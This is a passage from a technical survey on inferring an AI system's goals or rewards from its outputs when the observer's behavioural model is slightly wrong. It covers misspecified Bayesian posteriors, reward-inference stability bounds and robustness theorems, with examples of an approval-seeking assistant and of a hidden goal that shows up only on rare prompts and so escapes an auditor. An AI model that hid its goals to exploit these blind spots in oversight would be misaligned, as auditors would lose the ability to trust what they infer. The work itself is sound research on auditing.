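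Jewson reviews work by Bissiri and colleagues that defends updating in this way. They showed that the posterior is the distribution that best balances fit to the data, measured by −log q, against closeness to the prior. This holds whether or not the model is true, so a Bayesian can use a wrong model without pretending to believe it. The defence is reasonable if the purpose is to predict outputs, and of the two goals available, approval does predict the tactful assistant's replies better. But the observer wants to know the system's goal, and the argument does not imply that the goal that predicts best is the one the system has.

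### When two goals are almost equally close

At a correction rate of about 61.3%, the two goals are equally far from the truth. The outputs then favour neither goal on average, but the posterior does not settle at even odds. Berk gave an example in which a posterior under a wrong model never converges, and *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* explains that such a posterior can alternate forever between equally good parameters.

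In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) analysed a case much like the assistant's. Someone tosses a fair coin and compares two hypotheses, that it lands heads 40% of the time and that it lands heads 60% of the time. Both are equally wrong, but after 1,000 tosses one of them has a posterior probability above 99% in 73% of datasets, and after a million tosses this happens in more than 99% of datasets. The log-odds follow a random walk, so their average stays at zero while their typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. Log-odds of 5 already correspond to a probability above 99%.

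The same thing happens when one hypothesis is slightly closer to the truth. If the first hypothesis is 42% instead of 40%, the posterior eventually favours it. After 1,000 tosses, however, the worse hypothesis has a posterior above 99% in about 15% of datasets, and this share stays above 1% until there are more than 11,000 tosses. Yang and Zhu say the method can become "overconfident before it becomes reliable". They suspect this explains the implausibly high probabilities biologists often get for evolutionary trees. The first Bayesian analysis of that kind gave a tree of five great apes a probability of 0.9999 from 739 sites in the genome.

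With the tactful assistant, the true hypothesis is the one further from the data. After 100 replies, the observer is more than 99% sure of approval in about 54% of cases and more than 99% sure of accuracy in about 13%. Two observers who saw different samples from the same assistant could easily reach opposite conclusions, each more than 99% sure. Yang and Zhu found that strong support for the worse hypothesis arises when the hypotheses err in opposite directions, but not when both are too high or both too low. An auditor who compares a good goal with a bad one will often have hypotheses that err in opposite directions, because the behavior of a system with a few unexpected habits is likely to fall somewhere between what the two goals predict.

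### How accurate the channel has to be

The evidence and the possible error in the log-odds, 2nε, both grow in proportion to n, so whether the right goal wins depends on which grows faster. Let θ₀ be the system's goal and θ₁ a rival. With e(y, θ) again for the error in a learned log-probability, which is at most ε in size, the average evidence per output for the right goal is

E[log q(y|θ₀)/q(y|θ₁)] = KL(p_θ₀‖p_θ₁) + E[e(y, θ₀) − e(y, θ₁)],

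where p_θ is the true distribution of outputs under goal θ and the averages run over outputs of the real system. The last term is at least −2ε. The right goal therefore wins against this rival in the long run if

KL(p_θ₀‖p_θ₁) > 2ε.

One can think of 2ε as the resolution of the learned channel. With enough data, the observer will correctly distinguish two goals whose outputs differ by more than 2ε. If the difference is smaller, no amount of data guarantees this. With a perfect channel, ε = 0 and the observer can distinguish any two goals that produce different outputs.

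The condition is cautious, because it lets every error push in the same direction, which is impossible when probabilities sum to one. The average of e(y, θ₀) over the system's outputs can't be lower than −ε²/2, and the average of e(y, θ₁) can't be higher than 2εT, where T is the total variation distance between the two goals' true output distributions. So it is enough that KL(p_θ₀‖p_θ₁) exceeds 2εT + ε²/2. For an accuracy-seeker that corrects 80% of mistakes, the two conditions allow these errors:

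| Approval-seeker's true correction rate | KL divergence | Largest ε, simple condition | Largest ε, sharper condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.335 | 0.17 | 0.34 |
| 60% | 0.092 | 0.046 | 0.19 |
| 70% | 0.026 | 0.013 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 0 | none | none |

The tactful assistant fails both conditions by a wide margin. The observer expects an accuracy-seeker to go along with 20% of mistakes, but the assistant goes along with 42%, so ε is log(0.42/0.20), or 0.74. The KL divergence between the assistant's true outputs and an approval-seeker's is only 0.066. More test replies from the reference systems would not help, because the observer already knows how those systems behave and is wrong only in assuming that this assistant behaves like them.

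The observer can still identify the right goal when both conditions fail, as it would for an assistant that corrected 65% of mistakes. For whole replies from a language model, the conditions are probably too strict to be very useful. With an error of 2 per reply, as in the earlier 200-token example, the simple condition requires the goals' outputs to differ by more than 4 nats per reply. A typical reply would then shift the odds by a factor of more than 50, so an observer could tell the goals apart with little need for statistics.

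### A narrow bell curve around the wrong weight

Suppose the observer again allows mixed goals, with weight w on accuracy. The tactful assistant has w = 1, but the value that predicts a 58% correction rate is w = 0.41, so the posterior concentrates around that value as outputs accumulate. The observer concludes that approval matters more to the assistant than accuracy does.

In this case the observer predicts the correction rate perfectly. Jewson defines a model as correctly specified if some parameter value reproduces the true distribution of the data. The observer's model meets that definition, because w = 0.41 reproduces the data exactly, but the observer misinterprets what w = 0.41 means. With a richer set of candidate goals, the observer can therefore mistake evidence that the channel is wrong for evidence about the system's goals.

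The Bernstein–von Mises theorem states that, for a correct and sufficiently smooth model, the posterior approaches a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the maximum likelihood estimate as data accumulate. Its width matches the estimate's sampling error, which is how much the estimate would vary between samples. A 95% posterior interval therefore contains the true parameter in about 95% of samples. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, proved a version for wrong models. The posterior still becomes a bell curve, but it concentrates around the parameter with the smallest KL divergence, and its width may no longer match the sampling error.

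For a single parameter, let H be the curvature of the KL divergence at its lowest point, and J the variance, over outputs, of the slope of log q(y|θ) at that point. Then

posterior variance ≈ 1/(nH),
sampling variance ≈ J/(nH²).

With several parameters, the second formula becomes H⁻¹JH⁻¹/n, which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. When the model is correct, J equals H, so the two variances are equal. The theorem requires a single nearest parameter, a log-probability that varies smoothly around it, a prior density that is continuous and positive there, and tests that can rule out distant parameters.

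For the tactful assistant, the posterior standard deviation is about 1.11/√n. After 1,000 independent replies, the 95% interval runs from 0.34 to 0.48. Because J equals H here, the interval's width correctly describes the sampling error, but the interval lies far below the true weight of 1.

The 95% interval is also too narrow if the observer counts ten identical answers to each of 100 questions as 1,000 independent replies. Computed per question, J is ten times H, so the posterior variance is a tenth of the sampling variance. The interval then contains even the wrong value, 0.41, in only about 46% of samples.

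A wrong model can make the posterior too narrow or too wide. Kleijn and van der Vaart give the example of a model that assumes measurements have a standard deviation of 1. If the true standard deviation is 2, a 95% interval for the mean contains the true mean only 67% of the time. If it is one half, the interval almost always contains the true mean. Larger mismatches can bring the coverage arbitrarily close to 0% or 100%. An observer could adjust the posterior's width to match the sampling error, but the posterior would still be centred on the same wrong weight.

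*Bernstein-von Mises theorem for log-concave posteriors* (Brunel, 2026) proves versions of the theorem without the usual smoothness conditions, provided that the log-likelihood and the log of the prior are both concave (curving downwards) in the parameters. A Boltzmann rule with a weighted sum of features and a Gaussian or uniform prior meets this requirement. Brunel uses "misspecified" in a narrow sense, to mean that some parameter value describes the data exactly but the prior excludes it. The nearest parameter that the prior allows is then on the edge of the permitted range. The posterior's width along the edge shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, as usual. In the direction away from the edge, the posterior falls off exponentially and its width shrinks much faster, in proportion to 1/n.

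If the observer is sure from the start that accuracy has at least half the weight, the prior excludes the best-fitting value, 0.41, and the posterior concentrates near w = 0.5. Its average distance from that edge is about 0.014 after 1,000 replies and about 0.0014 after 10,000. Without the restriction, the posterior's standard deviation would have fallen only from 0.035 to 0.011. The observer becomes certain faster because the prior excludes the best-fitting value. The narrowing shows only how precisely the data determine the nearest permitted weight, which is 0.5 here, even though the true weight is 1.

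## When is the error in the inferred reward bounded by the error in the model?

A small error in the learned channel guarantees a small error in the inferred reward weights if the channel's log-probabilities curve strongly enough as the weights change. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) proved this in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* and showed how inaccurate the inference can be without such a condition. Skalse and Abate say there has been little other research on the question.

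Hong and colleagues consider a machine that interprets people's choices through a simplified model of human behaviour, but human psychology matters only for their examples and experiments. Their proofs use only two sets of probabilities: the demonstrator's true chance of each action, given the situation and the reward weights, and the observer's estimate of that chance. The proofs therefore apply to any demonstrator. For a language model, the situation is a prompt, the action is a reply, the true probabilities are the observation channel p, and the estimates are the learned channel q.

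The observer in this setting uses the maximum likelihood estimate instead of a full posterior. Let θ₀ be the system's true weights and θ̂ the estimate under q. The theorems concern the distance between θ₀ and θ̂.

### Two measures of the model's error

Both measures use the KL divergence of the true channel from the learned one. The worst-case measure takes the largest divergence over all situations s and all possible weights θ:

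max over θ and s of KL(p(·|s, θ) ‖ q(·|s, θ)).

The averaged measure uses only the true weights, and averages over the situations that the system actually encounters:

E_s[KL(p(·|s, θ₀) ‖ q(·|s, θ₀))].

Suppose the observer's model of an approval-seeking assistant is right for 19 users in 20 and has a divergence of 0.19 for the remaining one. The worst-case measure is at least 0.19, but the averaged measure is only about 0.01. Since the averaged measure can be small when the worst-case measure is not, an upper bound on the reward error is stronger if it requires only the averaged measure to be small. A demonstration that the inference can fail is stronger if it works even when the worst-case measure is small, because the averaged measure is then small too.

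The averaged measure depends on θ₀, so an observer who doesn't know the system's goal can't calculate it. A good fit to the outputs doesn't show that the measure is small. The observer could instead estimate the divergence for reference systems with many different known goals and use the largest value, provided the system under study behaves like them.

### The stability theorem

The theorem requires strong log-concavity. This means that log q(y|s, θ), as a function of the weights, curves downwards in every direction at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative −c, for some c > 0. If both channels satisfy this condition for every situation and action, the theorem gives

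E‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² ≤ (2/c) · E_s[KL(p(·|s, θ₀) ‖ q(·|s, θ₀))],

where the average on the left runs over possible datasets.

The version for unlimited data has a short proof. Let K(θ) be the average over situations of KL(p(·|s, θ₀) ‖ q(·|s, θ)). The average of −log q(y|s, θ) over the system's outputs equals K(θ) plus a term that doesn't depend on θ, so the best-fitting weights θ̂ minimise K. Strong log-concavity means that K curves upwards at least as sharply as a parabola with second derivative c. Its slope is zero at its minimum, so

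K(θ₀) ≥ K(θ̂) + (c/2)‖θ̂ − θ₀‖².

Since K(θ̂) can't be negative, ‖θ̂ − θ₀‖² is at most (2/c)K(θ₀), which is the theorem's bound.

This argument makes a weaker assumption than the theorem, since only q has to be strongly log-concave, and only on average over the system's outputs. It also avoids a gap in the published proof for finite datasets, which drops a term as if it were a KL divergence and so nonnegative. The term can have either sign, because its outputs come from a system with weights θ₀ while its probabilities are those for θ̂.

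Hong and colleagues call the bound linear, which is true of the squared error. The bound on the distance itself grows with the square root of the divergence. With c = 0.5 and a divergence of 0.02, the squared error is at most 4 × 0.02 = 0.08, so the distance is at most about 0.28. Halving this bound requires cutting the divergence to a quarter, 0.005. But KL divergence grows roughly with the square of a small error in the probabilities, so halving the errors in the probabilities roughly halves the bound on the distance.

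These numbers nearly match a milder case of the tactful assistant, in which an assistant that seeks only accuracy corrects 72% of the public's mistakes while the observer expects 80%. For the weight w on accuracy, the Boltzmann rule gives c ≈ 0.53, and the divergence is about 0.02. The best-fitting weight is 0.75 and the true weight is 1, so the actual error is 0.25. For the original tactful assistant, which corrects 58%, the actual error is 0.59 and the bound is about 0.7, which is not much use for a weight that must lie between 0 and 1.

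Hong and colleagues set sampling error aside by assuming that an observer with the true channel would recover θ₀ exactly from the available data. With a perfect model, their bound is therefore zero even after three replies, although three replies could never determine the weights. The theorem bounds only the extra error from using q instead of p.

### A change at the observed actions

The instability theorem applies when the actions are continuous, as when a pilot chooses how much power to use. For any dataset, any learned channel and any tolerance ε, there is a true demonstrator whose worst-case divergence from the learned channel is below ε and whose most likely action was, in every case, the one observed. This demonstrator's true weights are nevertheless far from the weights that the observer infers.

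To construct this demonstrator, Hong and colleagues start from the learned channel and pick true weights θ₀ far from θ̂. They draw an interval of width δ around each observed action. For a demonstrator with weights θ₀, they make the probability density inside those intervals very high and rescale the rest. They leave the channel unchanged for all other weights. The true channel then makes θ₀ the best explanation of the data, but the observer still infers θ̂. The intervals around n actions have a total width of at most nδ, so they can make the divergence arbitrarily small by choosing a small enough δ.

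The published theorem puts the squared error above half the largest squared distance between any two possible sets of weights. This bound fails when θ̂ lies in the middle of the range. The construction does guarantee a squared error of at least a quarter of that largest squared distance, which is still large.

In the paper's example, the action and θ are both numbers between 0 and 1, and demonstrators with higher θ prefer higher actions. The demonstrator has θ below 0.001, but a quirk multiplies the probability density of its actions by a billion in a tiny interval close to 1. The observer sees one action from that interval and infers that θ is close to 1. If the interval is 10⁻¹² wide, the divergence is only about 0.01.

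Owhadi and colleagues used a similar construction to prove brittleness. Hong and colleagues think such a construction is unlikely to arise in practice, because it is adversarial and doesn't require the data to be representative. In the example, the demonstrator acts inside the interval only about once in 1,700 times, even though no single action outside it is more likely than one inside. A large random sample would therefore consist almost entirely of actions outside the interval. If the learned channel were strongly log-concave, the weights inferred from such a sample would be close to the truth, however odd the demonstrator. The risk is therefore greatest when the dataset is small or the outputs are not selected at random.

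### Wrong beliefs and short-sightedness

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence for two specific biases. In both cases, the demonstrator and the observer's model follow the maximal causal entropy rule and differ in a single respect.

A demonstrator may have wrong beliefs about what its actions will do. For each situation and action, add up the absolute differences between the probabilities that the demonstrator and the observer's model assign to the possible next situations, and let Δ be the largest such total. If there are |A| actions, no reward is larger than R_max, and the discount rate is γ, the averaged divergence is at most

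[2|A| R_max / (1 − γ)²] · Δ.

A short-sighted demonstrator discounts the future at a rate γ_p that is lower than the rate γ_q in the observer's model. The averaged divergence is then at most

[2|A| R_max / ((1 − γ_p)(1 − γ_q))] · |γ_p − γ_q|.

The stability theorem turns either limit into a bound on the reward error, but the constants are enormous. The paper's gridworlds have five actions, a largest reward of 3 and a discount rate of 0.98, so the multiplier for wrong beliefs is 75,000. Guaranteeing a divergence of at most 0.02 would require the beliefs to agree to within about three parts in ten million. If the model uses a discount rate of 0.98 for a demonstrator whose rate is 0.97, the bound allows a divergence of up to 500. The corollaries show that the divergence vanishes as the bias does, but they are far too loose to certify a model.

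### Gridworlds, a lunar lander and ten people

In the 2022 experiments, the errors were much smaller than these constants allow. The first set used three 8-by-4 grids with walls, lava, a goal and a waypoint with a smaller reward. A demonstrator's moves went in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The observer inferred the reward for reaching the goal, which was 3, from 64 candidate values between 1 and 4. Some demonstrators underestimated the randomness of their moves and headed for the goal when the waypoint was safer. Others were short-sighted and preferred the nearby waypoint. In all three grids, small divergences came with small reward errors, and the error grew less than proportionally with the divergence. The divergence also predicted the reward error better than the size of the bias did.

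The second set used Lunar Lander, a game in which a pilot lands a craft on a pad. The observer had to infer the pad's horizontal position from 10,000 observations. Some simulated pilots misjudged how much acceleration their engines would produce, and others had not finished learning to fly. The results showed the same pattern as the first set.

In the last experiment, ten people played a version of the game with simpler controls. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the pooled recordings and treated it as the true demonstrator. The network tended to crash before reaching pads that were off to one side, apparently because the players misjudged gravity. The observer's model blended a near-optimal pilot with the imitation. As the imitation's share rose, both the divergence and the error in the inferred position fell.

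These results are encouraging but limited, because every experiment inferred a single number. With one unknown, the observer can't confuse one goal with another that has similar effects. The blended models also approached the true demonstrator directly, so the error had to end up small.

Assuming Boltzmann rationality, a common simplification, can still cause large errors in the inferred reward. *Human irrationality* (Chan, Critch and Dragan, 2021) compared an observer who knew how a simulated person was irrational with one who always assumed Boltzmann rationality. The wrong assumption made the inference far less accurate than the irrationality itself did. In one case, a person who could look only a few steps ahead went to a nearby reward because a better one was beyond that range. The Boltzmann observer concluded that the nearby reward was not much worse than the other. Skalse and Abate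 report that the same work found smaller reward errors when the model was less wrong, which agrees with the later experiments.

### Three objections

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to the Euclidean distance, the assumption of a unique reward, and the concavity condition.

Euclidean distance is a poor guide to how differently two reward functions rank policies, especially when the true weights are small. If θ₀ has length 1, an error of at most 0.28 means that θ̂ points within about 16 degrees of the right direction, but if θ₀ has length 0.2, the same bound allows θ̂ to point the opposite way. The bound can also exaggerate an error. An observer who assumes β = 1.4 when it is 1 infers weights that are 29% too small but in the right proportions, so they still rank policies correctly.

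Hong and colleagues acknowledge that similar weights may not mean similar rewards, and they suggest better distance measures for future work. They avoided measuring the error by its consequences because even a small disagreement about rewards can lead to bad outcomes in an unknown environment. That is a good reason to be careful about consequences, but it doesn't justify using Euclidean distance instead.

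The paper also assumes that only one set of weights fits best. Skalse and Abate reply that this is usually false in practice, while Hong and colleagues treat the ambiguity of rewards as a separate problem. But strong log-concavity already rules out ambiguity, so the two problems are hard to separate. If two sets of weights gave every output the same probability, log-concavity would make every output more probable at the midpoint between them, and the probabilities there would sum to more than one. Potential shaping always makes a reward function ambiguous if it has a free number for every step, though a short list of weights might avoid this. Skalse and Abate prove that, without this restriction, even the tiniest error in the discount rate or the environment's dynamics can lead to a very different reward.

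Skalse and Abate's last complaint is that strong log-concavity is opaque and that Hong and colleagues' paper leaves it largely unexamined. Hong and colleagues do offer the intuition that raising the reward for chocolate should never make someone who prefers chocolate switch to vanilla. They also show that the condition fails in a simple 3-by-3 grid, where going up from the centre is the best move when the reward weight is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. Because one move can serve different goals, its probability can fall and then rise again as the weight increases. They expect weaker conditions to suffice, but warn that anyone who relies on the bound when its condition fails could make a catastrophically bad inference "without knowing it".

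### Curvature in a Bradley–Terry channel

The condition is easier to examine for a linear reward with a Bradley–Terry channel, the combination that Bou and colleagues use for language models. Let x be the difference between the features of two replies, and set α = 1. The curvature of −log q along a direction v of length 1 is

g(θ·x) · (v·x)², where g(z) = 1 / (2 + exp(z) + exp(−z)).

If v is at right angles to x, the curvature is zero. With two or more weights, every single comparison has such a direction, so the condition as Hong and colleagues state it always fails. The averaged condition can still hold. If no reward gap θ·x is larger than m, the average curvature is at least

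c = g(m) · λ,

where λ is the smallest average of (v·x)² over all directions v. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use a curvature bound of this kind to limit sampling error. An observer can calculate λ from the texts alone, before knowing anything about the system's goal.

Large reward gaps make the bound much weaker. With λ = 1 and a divergence of 0.02:

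| Largest reward gap, m | g(m) | Bound on the error in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 0.000045 | 30 |

*Perfect Sampling from Pairwise Comparisons* (2022) points out that this loss of curvature doesn't depend on which item wins. When the gap is 5, the better item wins more than 99% of the time, and a gap of 6 would look almost the same. The table is pessimistic if most gaps are much smaller than the largest one. But the gaps between total rewards can grow with the length of the behaviour being compared. Zolnouri and Cayci prove bounds for comparing whole sequences of actions, in which the guaranteed curvature falls exponentially with sequence length. Comparing long conversations could therefore leave the observer with almost no guarantee.

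The error is even harder to bound when the reward isn't linear in its weights. Zhu and colleagues' bound for this case has a term that doesn't shrink as comparisons accumulate, and they leave open whether it can be removed. This matters for methods that use a neural network to compute the reward.

### Directions in which the data never vary

If the replies in every comparison differ equally in accuracy and approval, the curvature is zero along the direction that trades one weight for the other, so c is zero and the stability theorem gives no bound. If the features are almost inseparable, the bound exists but is loose in that direction. Suppose half the comparisons have x = (1, 0.9) and the other half have x = (0.9, 1), with a largest gap of 1 and a divergence of 0.02. The error is at most 0.34 along the direction in which both weights rise together. The bound is 6.4 along the direction in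 which one rises as the other falls, which determines whether accuracy or approval matters more.

Some flat directions are harmless. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) gives each item its own score, and adding the same constant to every score changes no comparison. Requiring the scores to sum to zero removes this ambiguity without losing information. A Gaussian prior also gives a unique answer, but the prior alone determines that answer in a flat direction.

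Zhu and colleagues construct an example with four actions in which the data barely constrain the reward estimate. Picking the action with the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however many comparisons there are. A more cautious method judges each policy by the lowest reward consistent with the data, and its loss shrinks roughly as 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons.

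The flat directions depend on which prompts the auditor uses and which texts they compare. Bou and colleagues compare the model's answers from before and after training, so their pairs differ only in the ways that training changed its answers to the chosen prompts. If training also gave the model a goal that affects only its replies to other prompts, an auditor would learn little or nothing about that goal's weight from these pairs.

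*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut et al., 2026) studies this problem for systems that make several choices in a row. In these systems, the flat directions, along which the reward can change without changing behaviour, come from potential shaping and from rewards in situations the system cannot reach. Only observing the system in a different environment can add curvature along these directions.

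But new environments don't correct a wrong model. Villin and colleagues measure the error by the reward someone would lose by following the inferred reward function, which avoids the objection to Euclidean distance. They consider a demonstrator who acts exactly like an ideal one with slightly different weights. Their bound on the loss has one part that shrinks with more data and a second part that doesn't, which is proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall. Zolnouri and Cayci find a similar split when the preference model is right but the observer calculates the features from slightly wrong beliefs. The part of their bound that more comparisons can't reduce grows with the square root of the error in those beliefs.

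## When does a small modelling error lead to a very different inferred reward?

A small modelling error can lead to a very different inferred reward when two very different reward functions produce nearly the same behaviour, because the error can cause one to be mistaken for the other. In papers from 2023 and 2024, and in Skalse's 2025 thesis, Skalse and Abate studied which errors the standard behavioural models can tolerate. They looked for guarantees that hold whatever the system's true reward is, and found few.

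### What it takes to tolerate an error

Let f be the observer's behavioural model and g the rule that the system follows. Each turns a reward function into a policy. Given unlimited data, an observer of a system with reward function R\* sees the policy g(R\*) and infers some reward function R_h for which f(R_h) = g(R\*). Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if it meets four conditions for all reward functions R₁ and R₂. The distance d is the STARC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders.

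1. If f(R₁) = g(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
2. If f(R₁) = f(R₂), then d(R₁, R₂) ≤ ε.
3. f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. f and g differ for at least one reward function.

In the first condition, R₁ is the reward the observer infers and R₂ is the true reward, so this is the guarantee the observer wants. The second requires the inferred reward to be accurate enough when the observer's model is correct. Without it, a model that can't distinguish two very different goals might still pass because the real system never behaves in the ambiguous way. The third rules out behaviour that the observer's model treats as impossible, since nobody can say in general what an algorithm will infer from it. The fourth only ensures that the model has some error.

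This standard is strict because a single pair of reward functions that breaks the first or second condition is enough to fail it, even if the observer would do well with nearly every other pair.

### The errors that pass

The Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models meet the second condition automatically, because reward functions that give the same behaviour under either model also rank policies alike. For such models, Skalse and Abate prove that f is ε-robust to g exactly when

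g(R) = f(t(R)) for every R,

where t is some rule that moves each reward function by a distance of at most ε. The real system must therefore behave just as the observer's model would if someone had slightly altered its reward. The third condition explains why. Every policy g(R) is one that f would produce from some reward function, which we can call t(R). The observer infers t(R), so the error is the distance from R to t(R).

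Suppose the assistant's rewards are 1 for correcting a mistake, 0.9 for changing the subject and 0 for going along with it, but training also gave it a habit of politeness that halves the odds of a correction relative to each of the other replies. Under the Boltzmann rule with β = 1.4, this has the same effect as lowering the reward for a correction by log(2)/1.4, or about 0.5. An observer who doesn't account for the habit therefore infers rewards of about (0.5, 0.9, 0), which are 0.27 from the true ones, and concludes that the assistant would rather change the subject than correct the mistake.

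The same habit makes the inferred rewards less accurate when the true rewards are smaller. If the true rewards are (0.1, 0.09, 0), the inferred rewards are 0.84 from the truth. If the assistant gets 0.1 for a correction and nothing for the other replies, the observer infers the exact opposite of its reward. According to Skalse's doctoral thesis, which corrects a smaller figure in the 2024 paper, the error is tolerable only if t alters a reward function by at most sin(2 arcsin ε) times its length after standardising, not counting changes that leave the ranking the same. For ε = 0.1, that is about 20% of the length. Because the limit shrinks with the reward, a habit of fixed strength exceeds it whenever the reward is small enough.

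Skalse and Abate had earlier studied two all-or-nothing standards in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023). If the inferred reward must rank all policies correctly, the Boltzmann model can be wrong only in its value of β. A wrong β is harmless because it multiplies every inferred reward by the same positive number. The true β may depend on the reward function, but it must be the same in every situation. Suppose the assistant has β = 2.8 on medical questions and 1.4 on trivia, and values a correction equally in both. An observer who assumes 1.4 throughout will think it cares twice as much about medical corrections, which is an error of 0.16.

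If the inferred reward only has to identify the best policies, the Boltzmann model tolerates much more error. It works for any system that takes every action sometimes and its best actions most often, so the difference between medicine and trivia no longer matters. The inference still fails with the politeness habit, because the polite assistant changes the subject 54% of the time and corrects only 31% of the time. The strict optimality model tolerates no error under either standard.

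### Distant rewards with similar policies

An observer rarely knows what form their error takes, and might hope for a guarantee that covers any error with a small effect on behaviour. Skalse and Abate call g a δ-perturbation of f if the two policies are never more than δ apart, whatever the reward function. They prove that f is ε-robust to every δ-perturbation that meets the third condition exactly when f is ε/δ-separating, which means that

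if d(R₁, R₂) > ε, then f(R₁) and f(R₂) are more than δ apart.

In other words, distant rewards must always produce distant policies.

To see why separation is enough, suppose the system's reward is R₂ and the observer infers R₁. Then f(R₁) = g(R₂), which is within δ of f(R₂), so R₁ and R₂ can't be more than ε apart. To see why it is necessary, suppose that two reward functions more than ε apart have policies within δ of each other. A system could follow f except that it swaps these two, behaving under each as f predicts for the other. Its policy would never differ from f's prediction by more than δ, yet the observer would infer the wrong one of the two. The result also matters for an observer with the right model and limited data, because a policy estimated from a sample is slightly wrong too.

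No continuous behavioural model is separating over all reward functions, for any ε below 1 and any positive δ. A model is continuous if a small enough change in the rewards makes only a small change in the policy, as in the Boltzmann and maximal causal entropy models. For example, one assistant might get a reward of 0.01 for correcting a mistake, and another might get 0.01 for going along with it. With β = 1.4, the first corrects 50.35% of mistakes and the second 49.65%. Their rewards are as far apart as possible, but their policies differ by less than one percentage point, and would differ even less if the rewards were smaller.

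Skalse and Abate accept that rewards this close to zero are unlikely, and an obvious remedy is to require every candidate reward function to have the same length. The thesis proves that this doesn't work, because potential shaping can add length without affecting the ranking. In the earlier example of an assistant that can ask a clarifying question before correcting, again with γ = 0.9, adding a potential of 2 after the question gives these rewards:

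| Step | First assistant | Second assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 0.01 | −0.01 |
| Ask a question | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Correct after asking | −1.99 | −2.01 |

Both reward functions have a length of about 2.7, but the first slightly favours correcting at once and the second slightly favours asking first.

Near-indifference may be more common in AI systems than this discussion suggests. A hidden goal that matters only in rare situations could have almost no effect on replies to ordinary prompts, which are most of what an observer sees. Even with a perfect model, an observer would need about 80,000 replies to tell 50.35% from an even split with reasonable confidence. If the model was off by half a percentage point, no number of replies would be enough. But a system with a faint preference loses little, by its own standards, when someone infers that preference backwards. The STARC distance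 doesn't reflect how small this loss is because it ignores scale. The direction of a faint preference matters mainly if someone later trains a system to pursue the inferred reward strongly.

### A wrong discount rate

In 2024 Skalse and Abate proved that an observer whose discount rate is almost right is not guaranteed to infer a reward that ranks policies almost correctly. They had presumed the opposite a year earlier. Their theorem covers any behavioural model that ignores potential shaping, including all three standard ones. If the observer's discount rate differs at all from the system's, the model is not ε-robust for any ε below 0.5. The theorem applies to any environment where the system's actions sometimes affect what happens next.

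The proof relies on the fact that shaping preserves the ranking of policies at only one discount rate. At any other rate, some shaped versions of a reward function rank policies in nearly the opposite order. If we measure distance using the system's real rate, the observer's model, which uses a different rate, treats some pairs of reward functions as interchangeable although they are about 1 apart. The second condition then fails for every ε below 1. If we measure distance using any other rate, the system behaves identically under two reward functions that are about 1 apart. The observer has to give the same answer for both, so that answer must be at least about 0.5 from one of them.

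In the clarifying-question example, suppose the system discounts at 0.899 and the observer assumes 0.9. The true reward for a correction is 1, whether it comes immediately or after a question.

| | True reward | First fit | Second fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at once | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ask a question | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Correct after asking | 1 | 0.999 | −999.001 |
| Value of asking first, at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.899 | 0.899 |
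| Value of asking first, at 0.899 | 0.899 | 0.898 | 1.898 |

The system assigns a value of 0.899 to asking first, and both fits reproduce this value exactly with the observer's discount factor of 0.9. The second fit adds a potential of 1,000 after the question. With a factor of 0.9, asking gains 900, and the later loss of 1,000 is discounted to 900, so the two cancel. With the real factor of 0.899, the loss is discounted to 899, which leaves a spurious reward of 1,000 × 0.001 = 1 for asking. Asking first therefore scores higher under the second fit, while the system prefers to correct at once.

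The spurious reward is the potential multiplied by the error in the discount rate, so if the potential has no limit, any error, however small, can produce an arbitrarily large spurious reward. Discount rates are also hard to determine. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates for people cover a fairly wide range, and that researchers usually choose the rate for artificial agents somewhat arbitrarily.

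Reward functions at the threshold distance of 0.5 are 60 degrees apart, although Skalse and Abate describe them as nearly orthogonal. An observer guaranteed that the inferred reward is within this distance of the true one would therefore still know something about the system's reward, though not a great deal.

### A wrong model of the environment

The same result holds when the observer is wrong about what the system's actions lead to. Even an arbitrarily small error in one outcome's probability means that the error in the inferred reward can't be guaranteed to stay below 0.5. This applies to any behavioural model whose predictions stay the same when reward is redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without changing its expected value, which is true of almost every sensible model.

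Skalse and Abate give the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When it tries to move right, it goes right, up and right, or down and right, with equal probability, and the other directions work the same way. One reward function gives 1 for each of the three rightward moves and −1 for each of the three leftward moves. Another gives −1 for going straight right and 2 for each rightward diagonal, with the signs reversed for leftward moves. Under both, trying to go right earns 1 on average and trying to go left earns −1, so the agent behaves identically. On a grid that isn't slippery, the first reward function favours going right and the second favours going left.

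For a language model, the environment includes how users respond and what its tools return. An observer who is wrong about how often users argue with a correction makes this kind of error, as in the earlier example with rewards of 276 for thanks and −824 for an argument. The theorem doesn't apply if the reward depends only on the text of the reply, because there are then no outcomes to redistribute reward across.

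### Options that the system never had

An observer can also be wrong about which options the system was choosing from. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with eye-catching packaging without noticing a cheaper packet that contains more. An observer who thinks the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes the packaging and doesn't mind the price.

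For a Boltzmann-rational chooser, the posterior after seeing choice c from the set of options C is

P(θ | c, C) ∝ P(θ) · exp(β R(c; θ)) / Σ exp(β R(c′; θ)),

where the sum runs over all options c′ in C. An observer who assumes the wrong set changes only this sum, but the sum determines what the chooser seems to have turned down.

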